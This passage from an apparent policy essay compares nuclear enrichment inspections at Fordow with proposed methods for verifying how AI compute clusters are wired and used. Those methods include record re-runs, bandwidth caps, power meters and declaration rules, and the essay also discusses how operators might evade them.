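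Inspectors could also check the operator's records by repeating some of the work. The operator would keep a record of every job, with the code, data and results. Inspectors would pick some at random and run them again on a trusted cluster. Suppose 1% of the records are false, inspectors re-run 300 of them, and a re-run always exposes a false one. The chance of finding at least one is then:

1 − 0.99^300 = 95%

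A re-run may miss a false record or cast doubt on a true one. The same AI program can give slightly different results each time, so inspectors would have to control this variation or allow for it. An operator could also design code and data to pass the test, and Baker and colleagues list recognising these as an unsolved problem.

Accurate records can still leave out some of the work, so inspectors add up the recorded chip-hours and compare them with the total the cluster could have supplied. A cluster of 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If verified records covered 95% of them, 360,000 would be unexplained, about 13% of what DeepSeek-V3 took to train. At that rate, the operator could hide a training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's in less than eight months, so either the records have to be nearly complete or the checks have to limit what the chips could do in the unexplained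 hours. Power meters could help with the total, but they are a poor measure of computation by themselves.

These methods require much more access to secrets than a slow cable does. The traffic between chips can contain parts of the model, and re-running a job requires its code, weights and data. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides vet the taps, that the devices reveal only the result of a check, and that the rules cover only very large uses of computing. The trusted cluster would have to be physically secure against both sides. Scher and Thiergart call for work on such facilities to start early, possibly in a neutral country.

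None of these proposals is ready to use. Baker and colleagues write that many of the technologies have not been built or thoroughly tested, and that operators could probably get around the technical checks until researchers make substantial progress. Some taps could be added to existing chips, but the strongest would need redesigned hardware around the chips. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need much less preparation, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

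### What existing hardware allows

*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford University report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, rates how well states could verify different kinds of agreement. It rates an agreement to pool computing resources for a shared purpose as already verifiable. It rates rules on the computations inside data centres "No" today and "Yes" after five years of serious effort. One way to verify such rules would be to install verification hardware in data centres and build a separate data centre, trusted by all sides, to check the results without exposing secrets.

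This seems at odds with Scher and Thiergart's estimate that a cap on links could be ready in under two years. Much of the difference arises because a cap only has to make one kind of job very slow, while the Oxford rating covers verifying rules on computations in general. Harack and colleagues also deliberately assume that training across scattered data centres will lose little efficiency. If that proved true even over very slow links, a cap would no longer work, and inspectors would have to check the computations themselves.

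## Where the comparison between cascades and clusters holds and where it fails

A bandwidth cap on AI pods would work much like the removal of the crossover pipes at Fordow. Both measures leave the machines in place and take away a connection that a forbidden use would need. The argument for treating the two problems alike has four steps:

1. The same machines can serve a permitted purpose or a forbidden one.
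2. An inspector who only counts the machines therefore cannot tell which purpose they serve.
3. The forbidden purpose requires the operator to connect the machines in a particular way.
4. An inspector should therefore check the connections as well as the count.

No agreement yet bans large training runs, so for clusters "forbidden" refers to a rule that governments might adopt. With that qualification, the first two steps hold in both cases. Operators can rearrange fuel-making centrifuges to make weapon-usable uranium, as Baker (2023) notes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. DeepSeek used some of the same chips to serve users by day and to do research and training at night.

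The third step is weaker. A single cascade at Fordow enriched uranium from 5% to 20% without feeding into another cascade. Clusters that serve the largest models now need many of the fast links that training needs. An inspector therefore learns much less from finding fast links between pods than from finding none, since without them the owner could not easily run a large training job there.

| Point of comparison | Cascades in Iran | AI clusters | Match |
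|---|---|---|---|
| Declared baseline | A DIQ, which Iran had to update before a relevant change | No known legal duty to declare a layout | Poor |
| Speed of a change | Minutes for valves; within a day at Fordow, by Iran's account | Probably minutes to hours | Good |
| Physical movement | Valves, and sometimes pipes | Often nothing, but cables and switches if the network is slow | Partial |
| Legitimate changes | About ten well-documented ones in 11 years | As many as two a day | Poor |
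| What an outside meter sees | Enrichment level, but not which cascade feeds which | The power rhythm of a large job, but not its purpose or network | Partial |
| Trace afterwards | Uranium and particles | The operator's records, and model files that are easy to copy or delete | Poor |
| Secrets an inspector would see | Centrifuge and cascade designs | Fairly little from cables, much more from traffic, code and weights | Partial |

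### A baseline to compare with

Inspectors could call the January 2023 arrangement at Fordow undeclared because Iran had told them how it would run those two cascades. Baker writes that the IAEA checks a plant's design because some layouts make violations easier to hide and because inspectors need accurate information to plan their visits. Both reasons would apply to a cluster. An inspector who knew which links joined the pods would know where to put a network tap and would recognise a new cable.

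A baseline for a cluster's work would be easier to falsify than one for its wiring. The closest existing example is the set of recordings of permitted work that Kimpson used to set up his monitor. To test what would happen if an operator secretly ran training during the recording, he added 90 seconds of training to the about 28 minutes of recordings that determined the monitor's alarm threshold. The monitor then completely missed a run in which training and inference freely shared the chip. It still flagged more than 99% of undisguised training, so an inspector who tested it with a known training job would have found nothing wrong. Inspectors can expose a false drawing of a cascade hall by looking at the pipes, but they have no similar way to expose a corrupted recording.

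### Changes that happen every day

The public record contains about ten well-documented changes at Natanz and Fordow between January 2014 and May 2025. An operator who moves chips from serving to training every night and back every morning makes ten changes in five days. An inspectorate notified of each one would be overwhelmed and learn very little. Commercial enrichment plants also change their settings to suit customers, but they can do so without altering the pipes between cascades.

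A declaration for a cluster would therefore have to set limits instead of describing a single layout. An operator might promise that no job would use more than 1,000 chips for longer than a week. Declarations that cover several modes can lead to disputes, as when Iran and the IAEA's inspectors disagreed about whether "separately or together" covered the new arrangement at Fordow. A numerical limit would leave less room for such disputes, though the parties would still have to agree on what counts as one job.

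A fast switch to training is less of a problem for inspectors because large training jobs take a long time. DeepSeek-V3 took 56 days to train. If inspectors came at random moments, once every five days on average, they would make about 11 visits in that period. Training only at night would help the operator a great deal if inspectors came only during office hours, but not if they came at random, because the total hours of training would stay the same, and so would the expected number of visits during them.

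Inspectors have less time to catch training on a larger cluster. If speed rose in proportion to the number of chips, 100,000 chips could do the same training in about 28 hours, and the chance of a visit during that time would be about 20%. How often inspectors need to visit therefore depends on both the size of the cluster and the size of the training job they want to catch. Enrichment plants are similar, because the time needed to make a bomb's worth of uranium depends on the number of centrifuges and the stock of partly enriched feed.

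### What inspectors could seal or remove

Under the 2015 deal, Iran removed pipes and stored them under IAEA monitoring. Nobody can do this with a software route, because an operator can rewrite a scheduler setting at any time and restore deleted software from a copy. Inspectors can, however, photograph cables and switches, seal them or have them taken away.

The comparison therefore works well for a cluster with only slow links between its pods, because the owner would have to install equipment before starting a large training job. It works badly for a cluster that already has a fast network throughout, which resembles a cascade hall with every connecting pipe in place and all the valves under the operator's control. A company that serves very large models has a good commercial reason to want such a network.

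Treaty proposals already address physical connections to some extent. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Five include limits on bandwidth or latency (the delay in sending data), and seven include on-site inspectors. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that inspectors could control the facilities they know about, because in the worst case someone could cut the power to the whole building.

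They think the system would fail first at finding hidden facilities. Satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Nuclear inspectors have had similar trouble. According to Baker, the IAEA's older safeguards system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared facilities, although the weapons programmes behind them were all discovered or abandoned before they produced a weapon. Checking the connections between centrifuges or chips at a declared site would not help inspectors find undeclared ones.

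### What a meter can tell from outside

A power meter might reveal a cluster's switch to training much sooner than an inspection visit would. Inspectors took five days to find the new connection at Fordow, and a monitor on the feed or product might have missed it. In simulations, five minutes of readings from a single meter on a facility's power supply were enough to identify nearly all undisguised large training runs.

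An enrichment monitor measures a violation more directly than a power meter does. It measures the quantity that the 2015 deal limited, and uranium enriched to 4.5% exceeds the 3.67% limit however the operator made it. A power meter picks up the rhythm of a training run's power use, which is only a by-product of how engineers schedule the work. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that servers dedicated to processing prompts might produce a similar rhythm, as might bulk jobs such as testing a model on a large set of questions.

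The chips themselves can also produce confusing signals. When Kimpson and colleagues measured a single A100, its power management produced a signal at 0.31 to 0.45 cycles a second whenever the load varied. Inspectors could list such signals for each facility and ignore them. But an operator who knew the list could adjust a training run so that its signal matched one of the listed frequencies.

In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari propose that an AI treaty should rely mainly on continuous monitoring, with on-site inspections as a backup. They base this partly on a database of 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015, in which inspectors from international bodies used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states inspecting each other.

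Their order of priority suits the search for a running job. It should probably be reversed for cables and switches, as it was in Iran's cascade halls, where inspectors learned about the connections mainly by visiting. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection of data centres as possible now, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous. The best arrangement may be to check the wiring on occasional visits and use a meter to monitor the computing work between visits.

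### What remains afterwards

Enrichment at Fordow left uranium in a cylinder and particles on surfaces, which the operators could not easily remove. A finished training run leaves no comparable physical trace in the building, and the chips look the same as before. The scheduler's log may record which chips worked on which job, but the operator keeps the log and could alter it. The trained weights also survive, but the operator can copy them elsewhere and delete the original. Even if inspectors found a copy, they might not be able to tell from it which chips had produced it.

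Late detection is therefore less useful for a cluster than for a cascade. Daley (2026) writes in *Proving the Negative* that a system which detects a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning." Inspectors who find undeclared enriched uranium can still seal it, and it stays in one place unless someone moves it.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes creating a lasting record of the traffic between a data centre and the outside world. Inspectors would capture all the traffic and store the time and a hash of each piece. A hash is a short code calculated from the data, and it changes if anyone alters the data. When the inspectors ask, the operator would have to show that the declared work accounts for the recorded traffic.

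Such a record would be much harder to falsify than a log held by the operator. But it would cover only what entered and left the building, so it would not directly show how the chips inside were exchanging data. It also would not establish whether the declared work was allowed. Unlike a uranium particle, the record would exist only if someone had installed the equipment before the run began.

### What an inspector would learn

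The wiring of a cluster seems less sensitive than the centrifuge designs that kept governments arguing for years about access to cascade halls.

Daley is more worried about what monitoring could reveal. He considers an agreement between the United States and China to declare every training run above a certain size. To check compliance, a monitor might want to know how many chips there were, how they were connected, how busy they were and what traffic passed between them. From this, the monitor could learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work.

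He also describes a cycle that can develop when a government afraid of spying restricts what inspectors may see. The restrictions leave the other side in doubt, so it demands more access, which makes the first government more afraid. He compares this with the nuclear test ban talks in early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. The two sides also disagreed about other things, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections.

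His remedy is to build monitoring systems that separate the answer about compliance from all other information, and that let the inspected side verify what the inspectors have collected. He calls it conjecture that this could work against a determined state. It should be easier for connections than for most things he discusses, because whether a link between two pods is slower than an agreed speed is a yes-or-no question, and answering it reveals much less than a full plan of the network would.

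### What published comparisons conclude

Baker offers the most detailed comparison of nuclear and AI verification and is fairly optimistic. He concludes that, with enough preparation, the main foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than ones that nuclear arms control has overcome. Governments would need affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and would need to start with a limited verification system that they could expand later, as they did with nuclear inspections. His rough calculations suggest that the inspections themselves would cost about as much as nuclear ones or less; the IAEA's verification budget in 2022 was about $150 million. His conclusion concerns checks that use mechanisms built into the chips, so it does not establish that inspectors could verify how an operator had connected the chips.

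Only some objections to an "IAEA for AI" weaken the comparison between cascades and clusters. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, points out that the IAEA cannot punish a state. Enforcement depends on governments, which change their minds, as the United States did when it left the 2015 deal. This seriously limits any inspectorate, but it doesn't weaken the comparison, because it applies to centrifuges as much as to chips.

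*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) raises a more fundamental objection. The IAEA gets its information by physically verifying nuclear material, and there is no equivalent for AI capabilities. Proposals that ignore this would copy the IAEA "without its epistemic foundation". The objection is sound for a rule about what a model can do, because inspectors cannot physically measure a capability. It is weaker against a rule about the speed of a cable or the number of chips in a job.

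Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that AI changes so quickly that inspectors would have to revise their methods constantly. They also expect recruitment to be hard, since international inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year and senior engineers at AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. They argue that AI is harder to inspect than a chemical weapon such as sarin, because sarin has no civilian use, while a cluster can train both medical models and cyberweapons. Centrifuges also have civilian and military uses, since they can make reactor fuel or bomb material. Of the technologies that inspectors already deal with, enrichment is one of the closest to AI in this respect.

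Few of these writers say much about configuration. Scher and Thiergart say the most, and their plan would use visits and cameras to confirm the links between pods. Daley mentions that a monitor might need to know about connections. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, assesses 24 of the IAEA's tools and suggests an AI version of its inventory lists, in which companies would report all the hardware in a data centre, including the networking equipment. Even a complete list would not show what the switches connected. Krawec rates the proposal as hard to achieve at present because no international body has the power to require such reports.

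*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) addresses the subject indirectly, by proposing extra scrutiny when patterns of computing do not match the declared work. That would cover a switch from inference to training if the operator had declared inference. Neither Wasil nor Andersson Sundén and colleagues discuss how operators arrange their chips.

### Whether operators have to declare a configuration

The United States came closest to requiring such a declaration. In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a reporting rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Its definition of a reportable cluster, as quoted by the law firm Mayer Brown (2024), covered machines joined by data-centre networking faster than 300 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of more than 10^20 operations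 per second for AI training. About 100,000 H100 chips would reach that threshold at a common number format. The department estimated that no more than 15 companies would exceed its thresholds for clusters and models.

The rule would have covered only some reconfigurations. An owner who joined several large groups of chips with faster cables could have created a reportable cluster without buying any chips. But the reporting duty applied to acquiring, developing or coming to possess a cluster, so an owner who already had one could have switched it from inference to training without triggering that duty again. A separate part of the rule covered training runs of more than 10^26 operations. A fleet like DeepSeek's in 2025, with 400-gigabit links but only about 2,200 chips, would have met the speed threshold but fallen far below the size threshold.

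The proposal seems never to have become a final rule. The duty to report came from a 2023 presidential order on AI, which AGORA, an online database of AI policies, lists as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*.

Newer laws on advanced AI in California, New York and Illinois deal instead with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026 calls for internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. An auditor could perhaps ask how a company's clusters were connected, but Mascellino mentions no duty under the accord to declare this.

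Rules specific to data centres have mostly addressed their effects on the electricity grid and the environment. A law that President Trump signed on 3 December 2026 makes certain large users of computing pay the transmission costs assigned to them (EconoTimes, *Trump Enacts Law Making Eligible Data Centers Responsible for Assigned Grid Costs*, 2026). A bill in Congress would require AI data centres above 50 megawatts to report their environmental footprint every year (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory*, 2026).

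As Rahman describes them, the EU's AI Act and similar laws on training do not restrict how operators connect their chips. He does not cover every European or Chinese requirement for data centres, so a relevant one could exist, but none is apparent in the agreements and laws that writers on AI verification usually discuss.

The most relevant proposal is a California bill introduced on 7 December 2026. According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, large developers would publish monthly reports, subject to independent verification, on how they divide their computing resources between reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers. If the bill became law, a developer that reported chips as serving customers while using them for a large training run would have made a false declaration. However, monthly totals would not describe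 the network or show which chips had worked together.

A cluster cannot have an equivalent of the breach at Fordow until its operator has some duty of this kind. If a company moved 10,000 chips overnight from serving users to one training job, an inspector could report the change but could not call it undeclared in the same sense, because the company never had to declare how it used the chips.
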